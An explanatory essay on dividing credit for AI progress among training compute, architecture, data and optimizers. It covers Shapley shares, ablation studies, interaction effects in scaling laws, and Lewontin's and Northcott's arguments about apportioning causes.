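# Dividing credit for AI progress among compute, architecture, data and optimizers

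## What is being divided when AI progress is credited to compute or algorithms?

Deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, has been the leading method in artificial intelligence since about 2012. Since then, developers have trained successive systems with far more computing power, and researchers have found ways to get more out of a given amount of it. Both changes improved the systems, and in a small literature researchers have estimated how much each contributed, usually as a percentage. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, credited 60–95% of the performance gains in language models between 2012 and 2023 to more compute and 5–40% to better algorithms. For image classification, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, credited about 45% each to compute and algorithms and about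 10% to larger datasets.

Credit for AI progress can be divided in a single correct way only under fairly strict conditions. Everyone would have to agree on how to measure progress and on which two systems mark its start and end. Each factor would also have to add the same amount to that measure whatever the state of the others, so that a given increase in compute helped the networks of 2012 as much as those of 2023. The contributions would then add up to the total, and dividing each by the total would give its share. Deep learning does not generally meet the last of these conditions. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained an older and a newer network design at a range of sizes. The older design needed 7.9 times as much compute as the newer one to reach one level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level.

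### The four factors

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Training the same design with ten times the parameters and ten times the text takes a hundred times as much, which counts purely as an increase in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year.

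Architecture is the layout of the network. The main example in language modeling is the move from the LSTM to the Transformer. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes text one token at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. A Transformer, introduced in 2017, relates each token directly to all the tokens before it and can process a whole passage in parallel during training.

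When data is counted separately from compute, it means the quality and mix of the training text. Raw web pages contain duplicates, menus, advertising and spam. Automatic screening removes most of this to produce filtered web text, such as the 2024 DCLM-Baseline dataset.

The optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch of examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves every parameter in the direction that reduces the error, with one step size for all of them. Adam keeps running averages of each parameter's recent gradients and uses them to give each parameter its own step size.

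The boundaries between these factors are partly a matter of accounting. Training on more text takes more compute, by the formula above, so Ho and colleagues' 60–95% for compute covers larger datasets as well as larger models. Erdil and Besiroglu count dataset size separately, so their 45% and the 60–95% are shares of different categories, in addition to the difference between images and text. Data quality is even harder to classify. Ho and colleagues could not tell whether a model needed less text because the text was better or because the algorithm made better use of it, and their algorithmic share includes both. A post in Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates* uses the term "software progress" for this reason.

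Algorithmic progress is usually defined broadly, as any change that lets a model reach the same performance with less compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute that a given capability requires. On that definition, a better optimizer and a cleaner dataset both raise algorithmic efficiency, and the total gain can be measured without separating their contributions.

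### Loss, gains and effective compute

Most of this literature measures performance by loss. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a long text. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1/4 has a loss of 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4), and one that always gives it 1/2 has a loss of 0.69. Some papers instead report perplexity, the exponential of the loss, which is 4 and 2 here. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a November 2026 essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives the logarithm of perplexity on the company's own test text as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. Loss has a minimum above zero because text is never fully predictable, and only the part above that minimum, called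 the reducible loss, can shrink.

A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's reducible loss, the part above a fixed floor, shrinks as the model and its training data grow. Ho and colleagues start from the version L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where L is the loss, E is the floor, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Researchers estimate the constants A, B, α and β from trained models. The second term is the error due to a finite model, and the third is the error due to finite data. If developers increase N and D in balance, reducible loss falls roughly as a small power of compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for their Transformers, with a floor of 1.9. With the exponent rounded to 0.1, ten times the compute reduces a reducible loss of 2.00 to 1.59, and a hundred times reduces it to 1.26. Halving it takes about a thousand times the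 compute.

Multiplying compute by the same factor twice thus reduces loss by different amounts (0.41, then 0.33). Researchers often avoid this problem by measuring an improvement in terms of compute. The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which compute would have to grow under the old method to match it. If the old method reaches a certain loss with 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one reaches it with 5 × 10¹⁹, the gain is 2. In the scaling-law example, a gain of 2 would lower the reducible loss from 2.00 to 1.87 at unchanged compute. The same improvement can thus be described as less compute for the same result or a better result for the same compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates progress both ways. A gain is defined only relative to a specified old method, called the reference algorithm.

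Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the cumulative gain from algorithms. If developers use 100 times the compute over some years and algorithms supply a tenfold gain, effective compute grows a thousandfold. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. Ho and colleagues' much-quoted factor of 22,000 is an extrapolated gain of the same type.

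The quantity being divided could be a fall in loss, a rise in effective compute or a rise in a test score, and the choice can change the answer drastically. Loss as OpenAI reports it covers only pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the later training that turns the model into an assistant or a reasoning model. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss on OpenAI's graph. He infers that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning. A change of tokenizer between models may distort the graph, but if he is right, someone measuring progress by loss would find almost none to divide in a period when test scores rose a great deal.

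The division of credit also depends on the level of performance chosen. Erdil and Besiroglu object to an earlier method that tracks the compute needed to reach a single accuracy threshold. Early models can reach an easy threshold with somewhat more compute, so algorithms look unimportant. At a hard threshold, early models might need an almost unlimited amount of compute, so algorithms get nearly all the credit. The estimated pace of progress can differ about tenfold between the two thresholds.

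### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose the quantity and the endpoints are settled. "How much was due to algorithms?" can still mean at least three things.

Dividing credit can mean asking what would have happened without a given factor. Researchers test this by ablation, which removes or reverts one component of a system and measures what is lost. Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, changed one component at a time (the optimizer or the way the network encodes word order, for example) and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most changes made less than a factor of two difference. Ablations measure causal effects within the range of the experiment, but the individual effects need not combine to give the total. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

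Dividing credit into shares that sum to 100% requires a rule. The usual one is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of how partners should split joint earnings. It averages a factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could have arrived, such as compute before algorithms or algorithms before compute. The shares sum to 100% by construction, so the total is not evidence that the factors made separable contributions. The averaging also requires performance figures for combinations that nobody built, such as a 2012 network with 2021 compute. Ho and colleagues took those figures from a formula fitted to about 231 models. Their shares vary widely with the endpoints. Algorithms get about 41% of the improvement from a 2012 simple recurrent network to a 2016 LSTM, but about 5% of the improvement from a 2018 Transformer to GPT-2.

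The natural way to explain differences among models at one time is regression, which statistically fits performance to the models' known characteristics. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fitted the scores of 809 language models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to training compute, developer and release period. The models date from October 2022 to March 2025, and the release-period terms are meant to separate general progress from differences among models released around the same time. Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores. Algorithmic progress common to all developers accounted for only 3–10%, depending on the sample, although the same regression implies that it multiplied effective compute by 7.5.

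Those two results are compatible, because a factor explains variation only to the extent that it varies. If all 809 models had used Adam, the optimizer would have explained none of the differences among them, but an ablation might still have shown that training needed much more compute without Adam.

Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This figure differs from the 32% because it divides a different quantity. It splits the fitted score of the single best model in a period into its estimated components, and compute's part of that score rose from 77% for the early leader to 88% for GPT-4.5. Quoting either number as "the share of AI progress due to compute" leaves out what is being divided, which readers need to know to interpret it.

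In practice, studies combine these methods. Ho and colleagues fit a regression and then apply the Shapley value to its predictions, and Mertens and colleagues use the Shapley value to divide the variation that their regression explains. The name of a method is therefore a poor guide to what a percentage means. The comparison behind the percentage is a safer guide, whether it is between a system with and without a part, an old system and a new one, or many different systems.

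### Who relies on the shares

Forecasters need these numbers to judge how fast AI would improve if AI systems automated research while compute stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues call acceleration self-sustaining when AI systems can speed up AI progress without any growth in human labor, training compute or other outside inputs. Whether that can happen depends on how much algorithms achieve on their own. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) predicts AI agents' abilities if spending on compute slows, which requires assuming a link between that spending and algorithmic progress. The numbers also matter for proposals to limit training runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses a draft international agreement that would cap runs at 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters expect the compute needed for a given capability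 to fall threefold a year. At that rate, a run at the cap would, after five years, match one of about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today, so the drafters also want to restrict algorithmic research. Forethought replies that the threefold rate is probably too high if compute stops growing, since many past gains depended on its growth. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on perplexity, which falls with better pretraining algorithms as well as with more compute, though he has not said where the first limit should be.

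## Why do causes that multiply have no unique shares?

A field 10 metres wide and 10 metres long covers 100 square metres. Its owner triples the width and doubles the length, so it now covers 600. Widening alone would have added a strip of 200 square metres, and lengthening alone would have added a strip of 100. The other 200 square metres of the increase lie in the corner between the two strips, and they exist only because the field grew in both directions.

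Call the width a, the length b and the area y = ab, with starting values a₀ and b₀. If the sides grow by Δa and Δb, the area grows by

Δy = b₀·Δa + a₀·Δb + Δa·Δb

The strips are b₀·Δa and a₀·Δb. The corner, Δa·Δb, is the interaction, the part of the joint effect that neither change produces alone. No measurement of the field can establish whether the corner belongs to the width or to the length. Assigning the whole corner to the width gives the width 80% of the growth, and assigning it to the length leaves the width with 40%. Splitting the corner equally gives the width 60%, and splitting it in proportion to the two strips gives 67%. The shares sum to 100% under all four rules.

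Choosing the order of the changes amounts to choosing which one gets credit for the corner. If the widening comes first, it adds 200 square metres, and the lengthening then adds 300 because it extends a field that is already three times as wide. In the opposite order, the lengthening adds 100 and the widening 400. A factor's first-in contribution is what it adds to the old system, and its last-in contribution is what it adds when everything else is already in place. For the width, these are 200 and 400 square metres.

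Banks have this problem when a forecast of loan losses changes between runs because the portfolio, the economic scenario and the models have all changed. Analysts commonly replace one input at a time and credit each input with the resulting change in the forecast. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, show that these changes sum exactly to the total difference in any order, but the credit each input gets generally depends on the order. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, another version of their study of image classifiers, say that the shares of AI progress credited to year, dataset and compute budget also depend on the order in which one swaps in the new values.

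When changes are small, it matters little which side is credited with the corner. If both sides of the field grow by 10%, the strips add 10 square metres each and the corner adds 1, so the width's share is between 48% and 52% however the corner is divided. Effective compute can also be drawn as a rectangle, with training compute as one side and the gain from algorithms as the other, but its sides have grown by factors of thousands and millions, so the corner makes up almost all of the added area.

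### One history, several shares

By Ho and colleagues' extrapolation, algorithmic progress between 2014 and 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute, and physical compute grew about a million-fold. Multiplying the two gives about 22-billion-fold growth in effective compute. They warn that no comparison in their dataset directly shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, so these figures are a worked example, not a measurement of what happened.

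If we treat algorithms as a pure multiplier of compute, we can convert these multipliers into loss using the exponent of 0.093 that Gundlach and colleagues measured on small Transformers. We start with a reducible loss of 1. A million-fold increase in compute multiplies it by 1,000,000^(−0.093), or 0.277. A 22,000-fold gain from algorithms multiplies it by 0.395. Together they multiply it by 0.277 × 0.395, or 0.109.

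| Reducible loss | Old algorithms | New algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Old compute | 1.000 | 0.395 |
| New compute | 0.277 | 0.109 |

The loss falls from 1 to 0.109, a total fall of 0.891. If compute is counted first, it lowers the loss from 1 to 0.277, which is 81% of the fall. If it is counted last, it lowers the loss from 0.395 to 0.109, which is 32%. Its average share over the two orders is 57%. Algorithms get 68% if they are counted first, 19% if they are counted last and 43% on average.

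An advocate of compute could truthfully report that compute alone would have delivered 81% of the improvement, while an advocate of algorithms could report 68%. These first-in gains sum to 149% of the total. The last-in gains, which measure what the final system would lose if one factor went back to its old level, sum to only 51%. The interaction between the factors explains why the first sum is 49 points above 100% and the second is 49 points below. On the loss scale, this interaction is an overlap, because once either factor has removed most of the reducible loss, less remains for the other to remove.

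Measured in raw effective compute, the interaction has the opposite sign and makes up 99.995% of the growth. Compute alone raises effective compute from 1 to 1 million, and algorithms alone raise it from 1 to 22,000, but together they raise it to 22 billion. Compute's share is less than 0.01% if it is counted first and more than 99.99% if it is counted last, with an average of 50%.

That even split says very little about the history. For a compute multiplier a and an algorithm multiplier b, compute's average share of the growth in effective compute is

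(a − 1)(b + 1) / 2(ab − 1)

This share is close to one half whenever both multipliers are large. If algorithms had improved 100-fold instead of 22,000-fold, compute's share would still have been only 50.5%. The share is far from one half only when a multiplier is small. With a twofold gain from algorithms, for example, compute would get about 75%.

| Measure of progress | Compute first | Compute last | Average |
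|---|---|---|---|
| Reducible loss | 81% | 32% | 57% |
| Effective compute | under 0.01% | over 99.99% | 50% |
| Logarithm of effective compute | 58% | 58% | 58% |

The effect of order on the shares also depends on how steeply loss falls with compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an exponent of 0.154 from the work behind the 2022 "Chinchilla" scaling law, which used a different tokenizer and different training text. With that exponent, the same two multipliers give compute 90% of the credit if it is counted first and 19% if it is counted last.

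### How far logarithms help

One objection to the last row of the table is that the trouble seems to come from adding up things that multiply, and that taking logarithms would avoid it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so there is no interaction term and the order doesn't matter. The million-fold increase from compute is 6 powers of ten and the 22,000-fold increase from algorithms is 4.34, so compute's log share is 6/10.34, or 58%. In doublings, compute supplied about 20 and algorithms about 14. Ho and colleagues attribute slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to physical compute. They appear to mean a log share, though their rounded multipliers give 58%.

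The objection is correct when the outcome of interest is effective compute and the causes combine as a pure product. In that case, there is only one answer to how many of the doublings came from each source.

When progress is measured by loss, the causes interact, because each doubling of effective compute lowers loss by less than the one before. Taking the logarithm of the reducible loss would restore the shares of 58% and 42%, but this requires subtracting the right floor. Gundlach and colleagues list published estimates of the floor from 1.68 to 2.01, which vary partly with the text. If the floor is left in, the interaction returns. It is also hard to see why the logarithm of reducible loss should matter to anyone using a language model.

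Averaging compute's share over the two orders on the loss scale gives 57%, which is very near the log share because the exponent is small. The average approaches the log share as the exponent approaches zero, and one half as the exponent grows. Compute's share still depends on the order, at 81% in one and 32% in the other.

Test scores can behave worse still. Consider a single exam question that a model answers correctly once effective compute has grown by some fixed factor. The worked example then gives the following credit for getting it right:

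| Growth needed to answer | Compute first | Compute last |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000-fold | 100% | 0% |
| 100,000-fold | 100% | 100% |
| 100-million-fold | 0% | 100% |

Either compute or algorithms alone is enough for the easy question. Compute alone is enough for the middle question, but algorithms alone are not. The hard question needs both. Compute's log share is 58% for all three questions. A real test mixes many questions of different difficulty, so how credit for a rising score is divided depends on which questions the test includes.

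A better defence of the 58% starts from the fact that compute and algorithms grew together, not one after the other. One can cut the period into steps so short that the interaction within each is negligible, divide each step's improvement between the two factors, and add up the results. If both multipliers grew at constant percentage rates, the split is 58 to 42 in every step and in total, whether the outcome is loss, effective compute or a score. This method also doesn't rely on systems that nobody built.

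This method's answer depends on the route between the endpoints. Suppose that compute and the algorithmic gain had each risen by equal amounts every year instead of equal percentages. By the time algorithms had doubled effective compute, physical compute would already have grown 46-fold, and it would get the credit for the large early falls in loss. Its share of the whole fall would be about 66%. Mei and Lin discuss this straight-line method, called integrated gradients, and note that a different route between the same endpoints may give a different division. The real route was not steady either. Ho and colleagues describe a sharp rise in compute around 2018–2019. Two laboratories with the same starting and final systems could therefore be assigned different divisions of credit merely because one bought its computers earlier. A historian might accept that, but it makes the method a poor basis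 for a forecaster who wants to know what each factor can do.

### Three reasons the parts do not add up

It helps to separate three situations that all leave an interaction behind, since they call for different remedies.

In the worked example so far, the causes multiply exactly, so an algorithm that multiplies effective compute by 22,000 does so at every level of compute. The shares are ambiguous only because the outcome is measured on a scale other than the logarithm of effective compute. Converting the outcome to that scale removes the ambiguity.

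An algorithm's gain can also vary with compute. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress could be worth only about 20-fold at 10¹⁶ FLOP of training compute. Suppose the new algorithms in the worked example give a 20-fold gain at the old level of compute and reach 22,000-fold only at the new level. Even on a logarithmic scale, compute's share is now 58% if it comes first and 87% if it comes last. The two algorithmic gains differ by a factor of 1,100, which appears only when the new algorithms run with the new compute. That factor could be credited to algorithms, because the old ones could not have produced it, or to compute, because small budgets could not have either, so taking logarithms no longer gives unique shares.

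An algorithm's components can also strengthen or weaken each other's effects. If two improvements each halve the compute needed when added alone but together reduce it only threefold, each has a first-in log share of 63% (126% in total) and a last-in log share of 37% (74% in total). For the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, the logarithms of the separately measured gains similarly add up to about one and a half times the logarithm of the joint gain. Conversely, two components that do nothing alone but give a fourfold gain together each have a first-in share of zero and a last-in share of 100%.

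Sometimes no rescaling of the results can make the shares unique. Ho and colleagues note that older designs such as the LSTM can be more efficient than the Transformer at small scales. Erdil and Besiroglu cite an experiment by Andrej Karpathy in which a miniature Transformer for images did poorly on the compute budget of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits. If a new design is worse than the old one with little compute and better with a lot, its contribution is negative when counted before the increase in compute and positive when counted after it. Rescaling cannot remove this difference in sign, because it changes the size of the gaps between results but not which result is better.

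If the causes simply multiply, a researcher only needs to choose a scale to divide the credit. If an algorithm's gain varies with compute, researchers also have to measure it at several compute budgets, and if the components interact, they have to train them in combination. Those experiments can measure the size of the interaction, but researchers still need a convention for dividing it among the components.

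### Bricks, mortar and forces

Geneticists had this argument long before deep learning. In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), Lewontin criticized the belief that a trait's heritability shows how little a change of environment could alter it. He pointed out that a simple environmental change might completely alter a trait even if its heritability is 1.0.

Lewontin's central example is two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can fairly measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be absurd. Lewontin concluded that when several causes interact to produce an event, it is "conceptually impossible to assign quantitative values" to the causes of that individual event. Only fully independent causes would allow it. Compute and algorithms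 resemble the mortar-mixer and the bricklayer because a training run's arithmetic operations have an effect only through an algorithm, and an algorithm has no loss until someone runs it.

Biologists had tried to avoid the difficulty by asking how much of the variation in height within a population goes with variation in genes, rather than how much of one plant's height comes from its genes. Analysis of variance, a statistical technique that splits variation in this way, always gives an answer. Lewontin objected that it answers a different question and that the result holds only for the population studied. He imagined two genotypes that both do better as the temperature rises. One has the advantage in the cold and the other in the heat, but their averages over the full range are the same. In a population that lives mostly in the cold, the analysis would show a strong effect of genes and hardly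 any interaction between genes and temperature. Over the full range, it would show no average effect of genes and a strong interaction. Removing a source of variation can even increase the total. If the genotypes differ most in the heat, keeping every organism in the heat makes the population more varied than before.

Mertens and colleagues credit compute with 32% of the variation in test scores, but this share is likewise specific to the models in their sample.

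Lewontin wanted biologists to study the norm of reaction instead, a table or curve that gives the outcome for each genotype in each environment. As an example, he plotted older data on how well fruit fly larvae survived at three temperatures, with one line for each genotype. Many of the lines crossed, which means the ranking of the genotypes changed with temperature. A scaling law is a norm of reaction for an algorithm, with compute as the environment and loss as the outcome. AI researchers have an advantage over human geneticists because they can train the same algorithm with several compute budgets, while geneticists, as Lewontin noted, cannot raise the same person in several environments.

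According to Lewontin, the analysis of variance reveals the causal relation only if the curves of all the genotypes are parallel, so that the difference between any two is the same in every environment. He thought that scientists assumed this too readily, because it seemed the simplest hypothesis, because any smooth relation looks additive near one point, or because a study over a narrow range had found little interaction. The field that grew by 10% shows how the last two mistakes arise. In AI, defending log shares means claiming that the curves are parallel on a logarithmic scale. That is true for a pure product, where the logarithms of the reducible losses fall along parallel lines. But the measured curves of the LSTM and the Transformer diverge as compute grows, so they don't meet the condition.

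In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, first published in 1988, the philosopher Elliott Sober (2010) starts with a case in which apportioning works. He asks whether a particle's acceleration is due more to gravity or to electricity. The question makes sense in classical physics because each force has a definite size whatever the size of the other, and the two add up to the total force on the particle. Newton's law gives the gravitational force produced by mass, and Coulomb's law gives the electrical force produced by charge. If the forces pull in opposite directions, percentages of the total become odd (3 units down and 1 unit up give 150% and −50%), but each contribution is still definite.

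Machine learning has no counterpart to these two laws. A scaling law gives the loss of a particular kind of network at a particular budget, so it already includes the effect of the algorithm. No pair of formulas gives the progress from compute without an algorithm and the progress from algorithms without compute, so there are no separate amounts to add. Physicists can divide the credit for an acceleration because they have two physical quantities and a physical rule for adding them, but analysts have to choose how to divide the credit for an improvement in loss.

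### Questions that do have answers

Does it follow that there is no fact of the matter about what compute and algorithms did? Robert Northcott, a philosopher of science, has argued against a conclusion that strong. According to Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, biologists widely accept that in a single case it makes no sense to credit genes over environment or the reverse. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, doubts this. He shares Lewontin's low opinion of the analysis of variance but holds that a cause has a definite strength once one fixes what to compare it with. His measure is

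E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W)

Here E is the effect, C₁ is the actual level of the cause, C₀ is a specified alternative level, and W stands for the background conditions, which stay the same in both terms.

He illustrates it with invented data on plants. A genetically modified plant with expensive fertilizer grows to 85 units. With average fertilizer, it would have reached 55, so the expensive fertilizer contributed 30 units relative to that alternative. An ordinary breed with expensive fertilizer would have reached 80, so the modified breed contributed 5 units relative to that one. Both figures are definite and concern an individual plant, a comparison the orthodox view would not allow.

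Northcott then gives a farmer a choice of upgrades. Improving the mix of fertilizers would raise the average height by 7.5 units, and improving the mix of breeds would raise it by 2.5. With a smaller change of fertilizer and a larger change of breed, the gains are 3 and 5, so breed becomes the stronger cause. Unlike factors in a product, the factors in his table don't interact, so the ranking reverses only because the alternatives changed. Even when effects add, which factor matters more depends on the alternatives being compared.

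The worked example answers many questions of this type. Reducible loss would be 0.395 instead of 0.109 with the final algorithms and 2014 compute, and 0.277 with the final compute and 2014 algorithms. It would be 0.168 if laboratories had only a hundredth of the final compute, and 0.135 if they had instead lost a tenfold algorithmic gain. Anyone deciding whether to limit training runs or algorithmic research would want answers like the last two, which a percentage of past progress doesn't provide, because they start from the present and change one thing by a stated amount.

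The choice of alternative also explains why ranking the factors can seem pointless. Northcott suggests that people who refuse to compare genes with environment are tacitly comparing each with its complete absence. A plant can't grow without genes or without an environment, so each is responsible for its entire height. Likewise, a model can't be trained without compute or without an algorithm, so this comparison gives each factor 100% of the credit, which is true but not very useful.

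Northcott and Lewontin therefore disagree less than they seem to. Northcott is right that interacting causes can be given numbers in a single case, and Lewontin's own norms of reaction are a list of such numbers. But these numbers are differences between pairs of outcomes, and they need not sum to the total. Northcott also says that no single apportionment is canonical. Lewontin is right about shares, the portions of one total that belong to each cause. When causes interact, the facts determine the four losses in the table and every difference between them, but not how to divide 0.891 among the causes.

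To answer even a definite question, someone has to decide what stays fixed, which the formula does not specify. Gundlach and colleagues found it nearly impossible to scale up a Transformer trained with SGD at batch sizes above 128, yet they cite work in which SGD comes very close to Adam with well-chosen settings. The loss with SGD therefore depends on whether the other settings stay as they were for Adam or researchers may retune them. A definite answer may also be unknown. Nobody in 2023 spent a frontier budget on the methods of 2014, so the 0.277 in the table comes from a formula fitted to much smaller models.

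## What does removing one component at a time show?

An ablation changes only one component of a model, so it can isolate that component's effect. Comparing published models cannot do this because they differ in many ways at once. Ablations on small models are a small-scale version of rerunning the history of frontier AI with one invention missing, which nobody can do.

The procedure has five steps:

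1. Choose a baseline, which means a network design, a training text, an optimizer and a value for every other setting.
2. Revert one component to an older version.
3. Retune the reverted system, because settings that suited the new part may not suit the old one. The most important setting is usually the learning rate, which controls how far the optimizer moves the parameters at each step.
4. Train both systems and record how much compute each has used when its loss first reaches a fixed target.
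5. Divide the compute of the reverted system by the compute of the baseline.

The resulting compute-equivalent gain is a last-in contribution, because the rest of the modern system is already in place. To measure the same component's first-in contribution, a researcher would start from the old system and add only that component. The two experiments can give quite different gains, as in this invented example:

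| Recipe | Compute needed to reach the target |
|---|---|
| Old system | 12 |
| Old system plus A | 10 |
| Old system plus B | 8 |
| Old system plus A and B | 4 |

Together, A and B cut the compute needed from 12 units to 4, a threefold gain. Removing A from the full system raises the compute to 8, and removing B raises it to 10, so the last-in gains are 2 for A and 2.5 for B, with a product of 5. Adding each one alone to the baseline gives first-in gains of only 1.2 for A and 1.5 for B, with a product of 1.8. The removals overstate the joint gain and the additions understate it because A and B work better together than apart. If their effects had overlapped instead, the removals would have understated the joint gain and the additions would have overstated it.

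Separate gains multiply to the total gain when researchers measure each one on top of the last. For example, if adding A cuts the compute needed from 12 units to 10, and then adding B cuts it to 4, the gains are 1.2× and 2.5×, which multiply to the total of 3×. Published speed-ups are rarely measured this way, since each research group chooses its own baseline.

### Old parts in a modern Transformer

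For their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues trained a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter, using about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. They tried at least three learning rates for each variant. Their target was a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every variant could reach. A model with that loss is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens, so the experiment compares very weak models.

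| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalization after each block → before it | 1.87 |
| SGD → AdamW | 1.67 |
| Sinusoidal → rotary position encoding | 1.44 |
| GeLU → SwiGLU activation function | 1.17 |
| LayerNorm → RMSNorm | 1.09 |
| One learning-rate schedule → another | under 1.05 |

Normalization rescales the numbers passing through the network to keep them from becoming extremely large or small, and LayerNorm and RMSNorm are two formulas for it. A position encoding represents the order of the tokens. The activation function is a simple curve applied inside each layer, and the schedule determines how the learning rate changes during training. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the parameters slightly at every step.

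A component's gain can change with the setup. Gundlach and colleagues compare their 44% gain for rotary encoding with published estimates of 10–30% and 70%. They expect the gain to depend on the length of the training passages, which was 128 tokens in their models. They also describe the baseline as using GeLU but equate it with a model that uses SwiGLU, so the gain of 1.17 may come from adding a component rather than removing one.

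### Why the separate gains do not multiply

Gundlach and colleagues then reverted four components at once: the activation function, the normalization, the position encoding and the schedule. They call the result a Retro Transformer because it resembles the original 2017 design. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro Transformer, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient.

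They explain this shortfall with an analogy. If a mechanic puts a Ford Model T engine into a modern car, the car may run far worse than a Model T did, because the old engine doesn't fit the modern gearbox, cooling and electronics. Someone who tested each old part this way would overestimate how much each invention had improved cars. Similarly, an old normalization method may hurt performance more in a network designed around its replacement than it did in its original setting.

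The analogy implies that the parts resemble A and B in the invented example. If only two parts had changed, a product of 3.55 from removals and a joint gain of 1.33 would mean that the first-in gains, from adding each new part alone to the old design, multiplied to 0.50. Those additions would do harm on balance. With four parts, the first-in gains can't be calculated from these two figures, so someone would have to measure them by training the old design with each new part separately.

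Nearly all of the larger shortfall on the whole path from the LSTM to the modern Transformer (7.9 instead of 21.7) comes from the same four components, so it adds little further confirmation. Dividing 21.7 by 3.55 leaves 6.1 for the step from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer, and dividing 7.9 by 1.33 leaves almost the same amount, 5.9.

The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The joint gains of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to models of many sizes. In a footnote, they report gains from individual training curves of 2.7 for the Retro comparison and 5.9 for the LSTM. The single-component gains appear to come from individual runs too, so 2.7 is the fairer comparison with 3.55. The figure of 1.33 also depends on extending the fitted curves below their range, which starts at 10¹⁶ FLOP, because a Transformer reaches a loss of 5.3 at about 10¹⁵ FLOP. Multiplying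 the four gains overstates the joint gain by a factor of 2.7 if the joint gain is 1.33, and by a factor of 1.3 if it is 2.7.

This matters for anyone who combines reported improvements. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that frontier companies regularly find compute multipliers, often of about 1.2, sometimes of about 2 and occasionally of about 10. Ten improvements of 1.2 multiply to 6.2. If they overlapped as much as the four components above, measured on a logarithmic scale, they would give about 4.2 using the individual curves and only 1.5 using the fitted ones. But if a company measured each gain on top of the previous ones, at the same target loss, 6.2 would be correct. Outsiders usually can't tell from ten separate claims which case applies.

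### New parts in an old system

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) did the opposite, adding newer parts one at a time to a plain version of nanoGPT, a small open-source reimplementation of GPT-2. The gains they measured are therefore first-in contributions. They trained each variant for 50,000 steps at two sizes and noted when its loss first matched the baseline's final loss. If a variant never got that low, they compared how long it and the baseline took to reach the variant's best loss.

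| Added part | About 50 million parameters | About 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| FlashAttention | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| FlashAttention, layer normalization and rotary encoding | 3.48 | 1.80 |

A Transformer uses attention to relate each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares part of the calculation to save memory. FlashAttention gets the same result as ordinary attention but moves less data inside the chip.

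Here, the joint gain is only slightly less than the product of the separate gains. It is 3.48 against 3.65 for the smaller model, and 1.80 against 1.92 for the larger one. Even this small shortfall may be noise. FlashAttention doesn't change what the network computes, so its apparent gain of 6% in the smaller model suggests how far a measurement can stray by chance. Layer normalization and rotary encoding seem to help in separate ways in this setup. An interaction measured for one set of components is therefore a poor guide to how another set will interact.

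Counting operations can also miss a speedup. FlashAttention cut the larger model's training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was exactly 1, meaning no gain. A developer who used the saved time for more training would record the benefit as additional compute.

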